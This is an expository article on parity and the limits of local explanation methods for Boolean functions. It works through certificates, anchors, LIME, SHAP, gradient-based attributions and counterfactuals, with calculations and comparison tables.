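# Parity and the limits of explaining Boolean functions piece by piece

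## What is a local explanation of a Boolean function, and what are the alternatives?

A Boolean function takes n inputs, each of them 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. Parity is the Boolean function that returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. On two inputs it is called XOR, short for "exclusive or". Engineers have long used parity to catch transmission errors. Flipping any single bit of a message changes its parity, so one extra bit is enough to detect the change. A table of the whole function on three inputs has eight rows.

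| x1 | x2 | x3 | Number of ones | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

One sentence describes the whole table: the output is 1 if the number of ones is odd, and 0 otherwise. But only some of a row's inputs (called "features" in machine learning) are not enough to explain its output. For example, x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 don't explain why the row 101 has output 0, because the row 111 meets both conditions and has output 1. The condition x1 = 1 alone holds in four rows, two with each output. Every other choice of one or two features also fails to determine the output. For parity on any number of inputs, the output depends on all of them, so no smaller set of features is enough.

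This is awkward for a large part of the research on explaining machine-learning models, which explains one output at a time. A trained neural network is too large to read, so researchers look for a short account of why it gave a particular answer on a particular input. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) states the underlying assumption that the model as a whole is too complex to explain briefly, but that "zooming in" on one prediction makes the task feasible. Parity is the reverse, because the whole function is easy to explain briefly but a single output is not. The restriction to zeros and ones is also less artificial than it sounds. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) explains text classifiers using a list of zeros and ones that marks each word as present or absent, whatever form of the text the classifier itself uses.

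### Certificates and rules

If we fix the values of some features and leave the others free, the remaining inputs form a subcube. For example, the eight inputs of a three-bit function are the corners of a cube. Fixing one feature leaves the four corners of a face, and fixing two leaves the two corners of an edge. In general, fixing k of n features leaves 2^(n−k) inputs.

A certificate for an input x is a set S of features whose values in x settle the output, so that every input agreeing with x on S gets the same output as x. Put geometrically, the function is constant on the subcube that S and x pick out. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, call certificates perhaps the simplest notion of an explanation. They want them small, because a certificate with fewer features covers more inputs. The certificate complexity of f at x is the size of the smallest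 one,

$$C(f,x) = \min\{|S| : f(y) = f(x) \text{ for every } y \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S\},$$

and the certificate complexity of f is the largest such value over all inputs. A function can be easy to certify at some inputs and hard at others. Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, give the example of OR, which returns 1 when at least one input is 1. A single feature with value 1 certifies the output 1. The output 0 takes all n features, since any feature left free could turn out to be 1.

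Certificates have other names in other literatures. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) lists "abductive explanation" and "sufficient reason". A certificate may not be the smallest one even if no feature can be removed from it. For the function x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at the input 111, neither feature can be removed from the certificate {x2, x3}, yet {x1} is a smaller certificate. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls {x2, x3} subset-minimal but reserves "cardinally minimal" for certificates of the smallest size, which is the size that certificate complexity concerns.

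Certificates tolerate no exceptions, and on real models that tends to make them long. The anchors of Ribeiro and colleagues relax the demand. An anchor is a rule A, a list of conditions that x meets, such that most other inputs meeting them get the same output as x. Two numbers describe it:

$$\text{precision}(A) = \Pr[f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A], \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = \Pr[z \text{ satisfies } A].$$

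In their experiments, they required a precision of at least 0.95 and chose the rules with the largest coverage among those that reached it. For a sentiment classifier given the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor was the presence of the words "not" and "bad". An anchor with precision 1 is a certificate if its conditions fix some of x's features and every input has nonzero probability.

In the parity table, the rule "x1 = 1 and x3 = 1" has coverage 1/4 and precision 1/2, no better than a coin toss. High precision can also be uninformative. Three-bit AND returns 1 only on 111, so a rule with no conditions already has precision 7/8 for the output 0. A rule explains something only to the extent that its precision exceeds that baseline.

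### A region and a simple function on it

Other methods return a small model instead of a rule. A local surrogate is a simple model, usually a linear one, fitted to imitate f near one input. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, from the 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. It generates variants of x by switching off random selections of its nonzero features, asks the model for its output on each, and gives the variants close to x more weight. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

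$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where the first term measures how badly g imitates f under the proximity weights π_x and the second penalises complexity. In practice g is a linear function with at most K nonzero weights, and those weights are what the user sees.

A local explanation of f at x is a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region that contains x and g_x is a simple function meant to approximate f on that region. This definition, from *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024), covers both anchors and LIME. For an anchor, R_x is a box, which on Boolean inputs means a subcube, and g_x is the constant f(x). For LIME, g_x is linear and R_x is roughly a ball around x, which on Boolean inputs means everything within a few bit flips. The region is only roughly a ball because LIME's weights fade with distance and have no sharp cutoff.

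Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure such a pair in two ways. The local loss is the share of inputs in R_x on which g_x and f disagree, and the local mass is the probability that a random input falls in R_x. For an anchor, the local loss is one minus the precision, and the local mass is the coverage. They consider both extremes useless. If R_x contains only x, the loss is zero but the user learns nothing beyond the output. If R_x is the whole input space, g_x has to replace f entirely, so one might as well use g_x instead of f. The second objection is weaker for parity, because a short replacement for the whole function is available.

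A local explanation therefore depends on its region, which LIME defines less clearly than anchors do. The anchors paper criticises LIME, an earlier method by the same authors, because a user who sees that "not" counted as positive in one sentence may wrongly assume that it does in another. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) formalise this concern in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proving that however accurate an explanation is on one neighbourhood, its error on some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the best simple function's worst error. An explanation can therefore be called best only for a specified neighbourhood. The neighbourhood's size also matters. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, note that as a function grows more complex, linear approximations to it usually hold only in smaller neighbourhoods, which overlap less.

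An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides up the credit for a single output. LIME's weights are one example. Another is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It reveals the features of x one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in expected output, averaged over all possible orders. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that such numbers are meaningful only relative to prior choices, above all what it means for a feature to be "absent".

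Researchers disagree about whether SHAP fits the region-plus-function form. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave it out because they see neither a clear region nor a clear local function. Han and colleagues include KernelSHAP, a common way of computing SHAP values, among eight methods that all fit a simple function near x and differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure error. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Han and colleagues let the neighbourhood be any weighting of inputs. SHAP has such a weighting, but it has no region with a definite boundary within which a user could apply the result to a new input.

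### Three meanings of "global"

The obvious alternative to a local explanation is a global one, but writers use "global" to mean at least three different things. How well parity can be explained depends on which meaning they use.

An explanation can also be a global rule, a single description that gives the output for every input. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a low-complexity model that approximates f well on a region. The explanation is local if the region is a ball around one input, and global if the region is the whole part of the input space that matters for the task. Under this definition, a global explanation is the region-plus-function form with the largest possible region. Parity has a very short global explanation if the rules can use counting, or at least XOR.

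A global explanation can also be a single set of features that suffices for every input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) calls S a global sufficient reason if it is a certificate for every input at once. This is a strict requirement, since any feature outside S must be irrelevant to every output, and Bassan and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that such sets often contain nearly all the features. Koriche and Bounia therefore study a softer version. A set K of features divides the inputs into regions, one for each combination of values on K, and the score of K is the probability that a random input x and a second random input from the same region get the same output. In their loan example, income alone may score poorly because the decision also depends on debt, while income and debt together sort applicants into groups that the model treats consistently.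 For three-bit parity, any two features score 1/2 and all three score 1. A perfect score shows that the features in K determine the output, but not how they determine it.

Finally, "global" can mean a collection of local rules that between them cover all inputs. A decision tree is one. It asks for one feature at a time, chooses the next question according to the answer, and ends in a leaf that gives the output. The leaves are disjoint subcubes, and the features along the path to a leaf form a certificate for every input that arrives there. A tree for XOR asks for x1, then for x2 whatever the first answer was, and has four leaves. A DNF (disjunctive normal form) is an OR of ANDs, such as

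(x1 AND NOT x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x2)

for XOR. Each AND describes a subcube on which the output is 1; these subcubes may overlap, and whatever they miss gets 0.

A piecewise explanation divides the inputs into regions and gives a simple description of the function on each, which need not be a constant. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) does this with feature effects. Its toy model contains the term 3·x1·x2, where x2 is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Averaged over all inputs, x1 appears to have no effect, because its two opposite effects cancel. Splitting the inputs on x2 gives an effect of 3·x1 where x2 is +1 and −3·x1 where x2 is −1. If x1 is also −1 or +1, the product x1·x2 is XOR with +1 written for 0 and −1 for 1. The term is then a small example of how an averaged explanation can miss parity and how dividing the inputs, here with a single split, can recover it.

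A few local explanations are weaker than a covering collection. The LIME paper also proposes SP-LIME, which picks a few representative inputs and shows their explanations as an overview of the model. This overview may well help a user decide whether to trust a classifier, but it doesn't show how the classifier behaves on inputs that those explanations don't cover.

### Functions to compare with parity

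Parity is an extreme case, and four other functions help to show which of its properties are unusual.

- AND returns 1 only when every input is 1, so AND(1, 1, 0) = 0.
- Majority returns 1 when more than half of the inputs are 1, so the majority of 1, 1, 0 is 1.
- The multiplexer, which Buhrman and de Wolf call the address function, has k address bits that select which of 2^k data bits it returns: with address 10 (binary for 2) and data bits 0, 1, 1, 0, numbered from 0, it returns data bit number 2, which is 1.
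- A random function gets its output column from coin tosses, one per row, so that three inputs take eight tosses and might give 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0.

AND, majority and the multiplexer all have short global rules, as parity does, but their certificates differ a good deal in size. A single 0 certifies the output 0 of AND, while majority always needs at least about half of the features. A multiplexer with k address bits and 2^k data bits needs only the address and the selected data bit, which is k + 1 features. But each data bit matters for some address, so a single feature set that suffices for all inputs must include all k + 2^k features. With k = 2, that is three features for any one output and six for the whole function. By contrast, a random function on many features almost certainly has no description much shorter than its truth table.

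Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) informally conjecture in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that a function can have useful local explanations at all points only if it is already simple. Parity is a counterexample to the converse, at least if "simple" means short to state, but not to the conjecture itself. A function with short certificates everywhere, such as the multiplexer, can test the conjecture.

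### Uniformly distributed inputs

Precision, coverage and local loss are all probabilities, so they depend on how often each input occurs. Unless we say otherwise, we assume that all 2^n inputs are equally likely, as if each feature were set by an independent fair coin toss. A rule that fixes k features then has coverage 2^(−k), and we can find its precision by counting rows of the truth table. Bassan and colleagues make the same assumption in their 2024 paper when they count the completions of a partial input that keep the output unchanged.

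Real data are rarely uniformly distributed, and Blanc and colleagues regard guarantees that hold only under the uniform distribution as a significant shortcoming of earlier work on approximate certificates. For parity, the choice of distribution can determine whether a short rule counts as an explanation. Suppose that in some data set x3 always equals x2. The two then cancel, three-bit parity equals x1, and a rule about one feature has precision 1. Or suppose the features are independent but each is 1 with probability 0.01. Then the output is 0 on about 97% of inputs, and the empty rule passes the 0.95 threshold for every input whose output is 0. Exact certificates don't depend on the distribution, because their definition covers all 2^n inputs, however rare some of them may be.

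## Why can no short rule explain a single output of parity?

A certificate for an output of parity must include every feature, so it can't be short. Suppose that S is a certificate for an input x and leaves out some feature i. Let y be the input that differs from x only in feature i. Then y agrees with x on all of S, so by the definition of a certificate it must have the same output as x. But y has one more or one fewer 1 than x, so its output is different, which is a contradiction.

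The certificate complexity of parity is therefore n. OR also has certificate complexity n, but only because of a single bad input, the one with all zeros. For parity, C(f, x) = n at every one of the 2^n inputs. (Random functions come close, since their certificates can usually leave only a few features free.)

Complexity theorists call the number of single flips that change the output the sensitivity of f at x. *Sensitivity versus Certificate Complexity of Boolean Functions* (2015) studies how far sensitivity and certificate size can differ. By the argument above, a certificate must include every feature whose flip changes the output, so it can't be smaller than the sensitivity. Parity and its negation are the only functions with the largest possible sensitivity at every input. If every flip changes the output, the output on 00…0 determines all the others, because we can reach any input from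 there by switching on its ones one at a time.

*Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (Kayal, Laplante and colleagues, 2026) describes certification as a task for a checker that knows some input z in advance. The checker receives an unknown input x and must accept if x is z and reject if f(x) differs from f(z). For a multiplexer, it can accept after reading the address and one data bit. For parity, it must reject the n inputs that differ from z in a single bit, so a checker that never errs has to read every bit before it accepts.

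### Tolerating errors does not help

So far we know only that a short rule has at least one exception. A rule with one exception in a thousand could still be a good explanation, so it matters how many exceptions there are.

Take a rule that fixes k features of x, where k < n, and pick any feature i that it leaves free. Sort the inputs that satisfy the rule into pairs that differ only in feature i. Each pair contains one input with output 0 and one with output 1. Exactly half of the inputs that satisfy the rule therefore have the same output as x, and when all inputs are equally likely,

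$$\text{precision} = \begin{cases} 1/2 & \text{if } k < n, \\ 1 & \text{if } k = n. \end{cases}$$

For example, the four-bit input 1011 has three ones, so its parity is 1. We can build a rule for it one condition at a time.

| Rule | Inputs that satisfy it | Of these, output 1 | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 16 | 8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x1 = 1 | 8 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
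| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/16 |

The first three conditions reduce the rule's coverage without raising its precision. The fourth raises the precision to 1, but the rule then covers only the input it was meant to explain. This happens whatever order the conditions are added in. With 30 features, a rule with 29 conditions still predicts the output no better than a coin toss, and the full rule covers about one input in a billion.

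Ribeiro and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem with anchors. They warn that a prediction near a model's decision boundary may need a very specific anchor. In their example, from a data set on incomes, almost any change to a person's description changed the prediction, and the anchor had nine conditions, out of twelve features. They also note that a rule matching the whole input is always a valid anchor, but its coverage is so low that it is of little use. Every input of parity is on the boundary in this sense, and its only anchor is the rule matching the whole input.

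Choosing each feature to check based on the values already seen doesn't help either. *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (2015) restates the known result that parity on k bits has zero correlation with any decision tree of depth at most k − 1, so such a tree is right on exactly half of the inputs. Each leaf leaves at least one feature unchecked, so by the pairing argument, half of the inputs that reach it have parity 0 and half have parity 1.

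### What remains after fixing some bits

The underlying reason is that parity keeps its form when we fix some of its bits. Write ⊕ for XOR. Then

$$\text{parity}(x) = \text{parity}(\text{fixed bits}) \oplus \text{parity}(\text{free bits}).$$

Once the fixed bits have their values, the first term is a constant. The remaining function is parity on the free bits if that constant is 0, and the negation of that parity if it is 1. In the example above, the rule x1 = 1, x2 = 0 leaves 1 ⊕ x3 ⊕ x4, which is XOR with its outputs swapped. "Zooming in" on an input therefore gives parity or its negation on fewer bits, down to the last free bit, instead of the simpler function it is supposed to give.

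In a classic 1981 proof, Furst, Saxe and Sipser used this property to show that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need more than polynomially many gates to compute parity. Fixing bits at random makes small circuits of this kind much simpler, while parity remains the parity of the remaining bits or its negation. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) writes out a later and sharper version of the argument for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

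The tool that makes this precise, the switching lemma, also shows how unusual parity is. Suppose a DNF has at most w conditions in each of its ANDs, and we fix all but a share σ < 1/5 of its variables at random. The lemma bounds the chance that the remaining function needs a decision tree deeper than d:

$$\Pr[\text{depth} > d] \le (10\sigma w)^d.$$

If we fix 990 variables at random in a DNF with 1,000 variables and three conditions per AND, the chance that the function on the remaining ten needs a decision tree deeper than five is at most 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. So a function built from short rules usually becomes simpler when most of its variables are fixed. Parity on the remaining ten variables always needs a tree of depth ten.

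### AND and majority

Unlike parity, AND has a one-feature explanation for almost every output. If x contains a 0, the rule that fixes this one feature has precision 1 and covers half of all inputs. The exception is 11…1, the only input with output 1, where a certificate needs all n features. For that input, fixing n − 1 ones gives precision 1/2, the same as on parity, and fixing n − 2 gives 1/4, which is worse than on parity. But this is only one of 2^n inputs, so the average size of the smallest certificate is close to 1 for AND, compared with n for parity.

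Majority is the more useful comparison because its exact certificates are long at every input. On 101 bits, the output is 1 if at least 51 bits are 1. A certificate for the output 1 must fix 51 ones, because if it fixed only 50, the other 51 bits could all be 0. Bassan and colleagues (2024) use a threshold function of this sort to show that one input can have exponentially many smallest certificates. For majority on 101 bits, the input 11…1 has about 2 × 10^29 of them, while every input of parity has exactly one certificate.

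If we allow errors, majority becomes much easier to explain. Suppose the output is 1 and a rule fixes k features that agree with it, so that they are all 1. The other 101 − k bits are fair coins. The number of ones among them has mean (101 − k)/2 and standard deviation √(101 − k)/2, and the output is 1 if this number is at least 51 − k. To approximate the count with a normal distribution, we put the cut-off halfway between whole numbers, at 50.5 − k, which is k/2 below the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

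$$\text{precision} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt{101-k}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For k = 10 this is Φ(1.05), or about 85%, and for k = 20 it is Φ(2.22), or about 99%.

| Agreeing features in the rule | Precision, majority on 101 bits | Precision, parity on 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | about 85% | 50% |
| 20 | about 99% | 50% |
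| 51 | 100% | 50% |
| 100 | (not every input has so many) | 50% |

Sixteen agreeing features are enough to pass the 0.95 threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues use for anchors. An exact certificate requires more than three times as many, but sixteen is still a lot for a person to take in.

The reduction in size can be far larger. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 binary features, where the model returns 1 when their weighted sum is at least 1,250. The first feature has weight 1,000 and each of the others has weight 1. On the input with all ones, an exact certificate needs the first feature and 250 others. But the first feature alone gives a precision of at least 0.999999, because about 500 of the other 999 features will be 1 by chance and only 250 are needed.

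In both examples, turning on a feature never changes the output from 1 to 0, whatever the other features are. Evidence can therefore be added up one feature at a time, and the features a rule leaves free mostly average out. Functions with this property are called monotone, and *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) shows that it also makes certificates quick to find. In parity, a bit's effect depends on all the others. Turning on x1 changes the output from 0 to 1 for half of the settings of the other bits and from 1 to 0 for the rest, so x1 alone is no evidence for either output.

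### When the bits are not fair coins

The pairing argument that precision is exactly 1/2 requires the two inputs in each pair to be equally likely. One free feature is enough to ensure this if it is equally likely to take either value, independently of the other features, even if those are highly predictable.

Now suppose instead that every bit is 1 with probability p, independently of the rest. A rule that fixes k bits leaves m = n − k free. Write each free bit as +1 if it is 0 and −1 if it is 1, so that the product of these numbers is +1 exactly when the number of ones is even. Each factor has mean 1 − 2p, and since the bits are independent, the product has mean (1 − 2p)^m. The probability of an even number of ones is therefore (1 + (1 − 2p)^m)/2. If the rule predicts whichever output is more likely, its precision is

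$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|1-2p|^{\,n-k}}{2}.$$

Cryptographers call this calculation the piling-up lemma, and it also appears in unrelated fields. *Uniform threshold for fixation of the stochastic sandpile model on the line* (2020), for example, proves it in a few lines for a model of sandpiles.

With p = 0.01 and n = 20, the empty rule is right about 83% of the time, since (1 + 0.98^20)/2 is about 0.83. Fixing 10 bits raises the precision to 91%, and fixing 15 raises it to 95%, so precision now rises gradually instead of jumping from 1/2 to 1. This is mostly because parity hardly differs from OR when ones are so rare. The two functions are equal on every input with at most one 1, and about 98% of inputs are of this kind.

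The gain disappears quickly as the number of features grows. With 200 features and the same p, the empty rule is right only 51% of the time. A rule that reaches 95% can still leave at most five bits free, so it now needs 195 conditions. The gain also depends on the bits being very predictable. If only one bit is free, the precision is the larger of p and 1 − p, so when p lies between 0.05 and 0.95, a rule must fix all n features to have a precision above 0.95.

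The more likely output may also differ from the output of x. For example, the 20-bit input whose only 1 is x5 has parity 1, but 0 is more likely when no bits are fixed, so the empty rule has a precision of only 17% as an explanation of this output. The rule x5 = 1 raises the precision to 84%. If we instead fix the other 19 bits at 0 and leave x5 free, the precision falls to 1%, because x5 is 0 in 99% of cases. Adding the last condition, x5 = 1, then raises it to 100%. Bassan and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that the precision of local explanations is not monotone, meaning that it can fall as we add features.

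Dependence between features can shorten explanations much more than bias can. Suppose the n bits encode a category, such as a country, with exactly one bit switched on. The number of ones is then always 1, so parity is constant on every possible input, and the empty rule explains it without error. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) generalizes this idea to other classifiers by defining certificates only over inputs that satisfy a known constraint. It finds cases where every certificate that ignores the constraint is much larger than those that use it. For parity, such a constraint is a fact about the data, so a user cannot predict from the rule alone what the function outputs on an input that breaks the constraint.

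### Error-tolerant certificates

In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) call a set of features an ε-error certificate for x if the rule that fixes those features to their values in x has precision at least 1 − ε under uniform inputs. The certificate is exact when ε = 0. They point out that a function can have a one-feature certificate with an error of 0.01 at an input where the only exact certificate contains every feature.

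Their main result is an algorithm that finds such certificates by querying f. For at least a 1 − δ fraction of inputs, it returns an ε-error certificate whose size is at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the average certificate complexity of f, which is the mean of C(f, x) over all inputs rather than the maximum. The guarantee can therefore be strong even if a few inputs need large certificates, as with AND, where nearly every input has a certificate of size 1.

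For parity, the guarantee is true but trivial. The average certificate complexity is n, so the theorem guarantees a certificate of size at most some polynomial in n, but no set of features has more than n members anyway. A better algorithm couldn't improve on this, because the smallest ε-error certificate has size n for any ε below 1/2 and is the empty set at ε = 1/2.

The guarantee is useful again if parity involves only a few of the available features. Suppose f is the XOR of two unknown features out of 1,000. Every input then has a certificate of size two, and the theorem's bound on the size doesn't depend on the other 998 features. The greedy search for anchors has no such bound, because it adds whichever feature raises precision most. Either relevant feature alone leaves precision at 1/2, just as an irrelevant one does, so the search may add all 998 irrelevant features before the two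 relevant ones.

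## What do LIME, SHAP, gradients and counterfactuals say about parity?

Attribution methods work with numbers, so it helps to write a bit as +1 if it is 0 and −1 if it is 1, as in the calculation for biased bits above. Parity is then simply the product of its inputs,

$$\chi(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n,$$

which is +1 when the number of ones is even and −1 when it is odd. The input 1011, for example, becomes (−1, +1, −1, −1), and its output is −1. Flipping any bit reverses the sign of the product.

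### LIME

LIME fits a linear model to the outputs on random variants of x. To get an exact answer, we can simplify its sampling: keep each feature with probability q, flip it otherwise, and suppose that the number of samples is unlimited. Let z_i be 1 if feature i keeps its value and 0 if it flips. Since the flips are independent, the least-squares weight of z_i is the average output when feature i keeps its value minus the average output when it flips. Each of the other n − 1 features multiplies both averages by q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so

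$$w_i = 2\chi(x)(2q-1)^{n-1}.$$

Every feature gets the same weight, which is zero at q = 1/2, where the variants are uniformly random inputs. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, a 2020 analysis of LIME on tabular data, shows that features the model doesn't use also get weight zero, apart from sampling noise. So at q = 1/2, a user would see the same result for 20-bit parity as for a function that ignores all 20 bits.

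Smaller neighbourhoods give nonzero weights, but the fit stays poor for a long time. With r = 2q − 1, the linear model explains a share

$$R^2 = \frac{n(1-r^2)\,r^{2n-2}}{1-r^{2n}}$$

of the variance in the outputs. For 20-bit parity this gives:

| q | Expected flips per variant | Variants identical to x | Size of each weight | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | about 0.0001% | 0 | 0% |
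| 0.9 | 2 | 12% | 0.03 | 0.15% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% | 0.27 | 7% |
| 0.975 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.75 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.36 | 66% |
| 0.995 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.65 | 82% |

The fit explains more than half of the variance only when the expected number of flips per variant is below about a third. Most variants are then x itself, and most of the others differ from it in one bit. The linear model captures the fact that any single flip reverses the output, but this pattern doesn't extend to two flips. As the weights approach 2χ(x), the model's prediction after two flips approaches −3χ(x), while the actual output is χ(x).

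For 20-bit AND at the all-ones input, again with q = 0.9, the weights are also equal, but they are about nine times as large as for parity, and the fit explains 31% of the variance. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives formulas for LIME's actual procedure on a text model of this kind, which returns 1 only if every word in some set is present. The formulas also treat all the words in the set alike.

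LIME's actual procedure switches off only features present in x and favours variants close to x. It treats all those features alike, so on parity it should still give equal weight to every feature that equals 1 in x. But if LIME shows only five features and x has twelve ones, which five the user sees depends on sampling noise.

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled variants and showing it to the user. At q = 0.9 the fit would be a clear warning. But at q = 0.995 the user would see a respectable 82%, so the measure is safe only if the user also knows how small the neighbourhood is.

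### SHAP

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Let v(S) be the expected output when we know only the features of x in the set S. The SHAP value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

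For parity with uniform inputs, v(S) = 0 unless S contains every feature, by the pairing argument. Once all the features are known, the expected output jumps to χ(x). A feature therefore gets credit only in the orders where it comes last, which happens with probability 1/n, so

$$\phi_i = \frac{\chi(x)}{n}.$$

Every feature gets a SHAP value of −1/4 on the input 1011, as it does on the other seven four-bit inputs with an odd number of ones. The values depend on the input only through its output, so someone who knows the output and the number of features learns nothing more about the input from them.

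SHAP can also give every feature the same value on functions other than parity. On four-bit AND, with outputs 0 and 1, each feature gets about 0.234 at the input 1111. At 0111, however, x1 gets −0.234 and each of the others gets +0.057, so the values identify x1 as the one feature that forces the output to be 0. SHAP never singles out a feature on parity, because all the features get equal values at every input.

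Lundberg and Lee treat an attribution as a small model that starts from the average output and adds φ_i for each feature whose value we know. They prove that SHAP values are the only choice of φ_i that meets three conditions. First, the small model must match f at x. Second, missing features must get a value of zero. Third, if f changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, that feature's value must not fall.

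These are reasonable conditions, but the small model they single out is wrong about parity. Suppose a 20-bit input has output −1, so each bit gets −0.05. If we know ten of the bits, the small model predicts an expected output of −0.5, which would mean a 75% chance that the output is −1, when the true chance is 50%. The small model is right only when we know none of the bits or all of them.

### Gradients and two experiments on XOR

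A Boolean function has no gradient until we extend it to values between the Boolean inputs. The product x1·x2⋯xn is a natural extension of parity, and its derivative with respect to x_i is the product of the other bits. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call the gradient times the feature's value a reasonable starting point for attribution. For parity, this attribution equals χ(x) for every feature.

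A trained network may extend parity in some other way. It can compute parity perfectly and still be flat around every Boolean input, so that all its gradients there are zero. The gradient therefore depends on how the network behaves between Boolean inputs, which parity does not determine. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) defines SmoothGrad as the average of the gradient over a distribution of inputs. This averaging doesn't help. If we use the product as the extension and the same random flips as for LIME, the average gradient times x_i is χ(x)(2q − 1)^(n−1), half of LIME's weight.

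Sundararajan and colleagues also object to plain gradients because a function can be flat at x even if its value there differs from its value at some neutral baseline x′. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

The attributions from integrated gradients always sum to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. If the baseline is the centre of the cube, where all coordinates are 0, every feature gets χ(x)/n, just as it does with SHAP.

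If the baseline is instead the input 00…0, a bit that is 0 in x gets an attribution of zero because it doesn't change along the line. The m ones in x share χ(x) − 1 equally. Each gets −2/m if m is odd and zero if m is even, so every attribution is zero for half of all inputs. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the dependence on the baseline with the product of two features coded as 0 and 1. At (1, 1), Integrated Gradients returns (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0, 0), but (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0).

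In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) applied Integrated Gradients to a neural network that computes XOR. With the all-zeros baseline, both features received zero attribution at (0, 0) and at (1, 1). The output is 0 in both cases, but (0, 0) is the baseline itself, while (1, 1) changes both features and the effects cancel. To distinguish the two inputs, they introduced Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients to its own attributions and so returns a number for every pair of features.

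We can check this by hand by writing XOR as x1 + x2 − 2x1·x2, with bits 0 and 1. At (1, 1), each feature's attribution of zero splits into +1/2 for the feature itself and −1/2 for its interaction with the other. At (0, 0), all these values are zero. Janizek and colleagues likewise conclude from their network that each feature alone would raise the output, but the interaction brings it back down.

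This is an improvement for two bits, but a smaller one for more bits. On n-bit parity, with the centre of the cube as the baseline, Integrated Hessians returns an n-by-n table in which every entry is χ(x)/n², so the table again depends only on the output.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, compared importance scores on XOR. They drew 10,000 samples of two fair bits and trained a perfectly accurate classifier with XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees.

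| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| XGBoost's built-in importance | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation and other one-feature measures of dependence | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy gain from a model with one feature | 0 | 0 |

The built-in score credits a feature with the accuracy it adds in the branches that use it, and may favour either x1 or x2 depending on the run. The result is lopsided probably because a tree's first split on XOR adds no accuracy and its second adds all of it, so the feature used second gets all the credit. Fryer and colleagues call this misleading, and SHAP's equal split is clearly better. But a model that simply added the two features would also get an equal split, so a user couldn't tell from it that the function is XOR.

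### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines this change as one that gives some variables new values, leaves all others the same, and is ideally as small as possible.

Flipping any single bit changes the output of parity, so every n-bit input has n equally near counterfactuals, and nothing in the definition of a counterfactual favors one over another. But for AND, the input 0111 has only one nearest counterfactual, reached by flipping x1. For majority on 101 bits, if every bit is 1, the output changes only after 51 flips.

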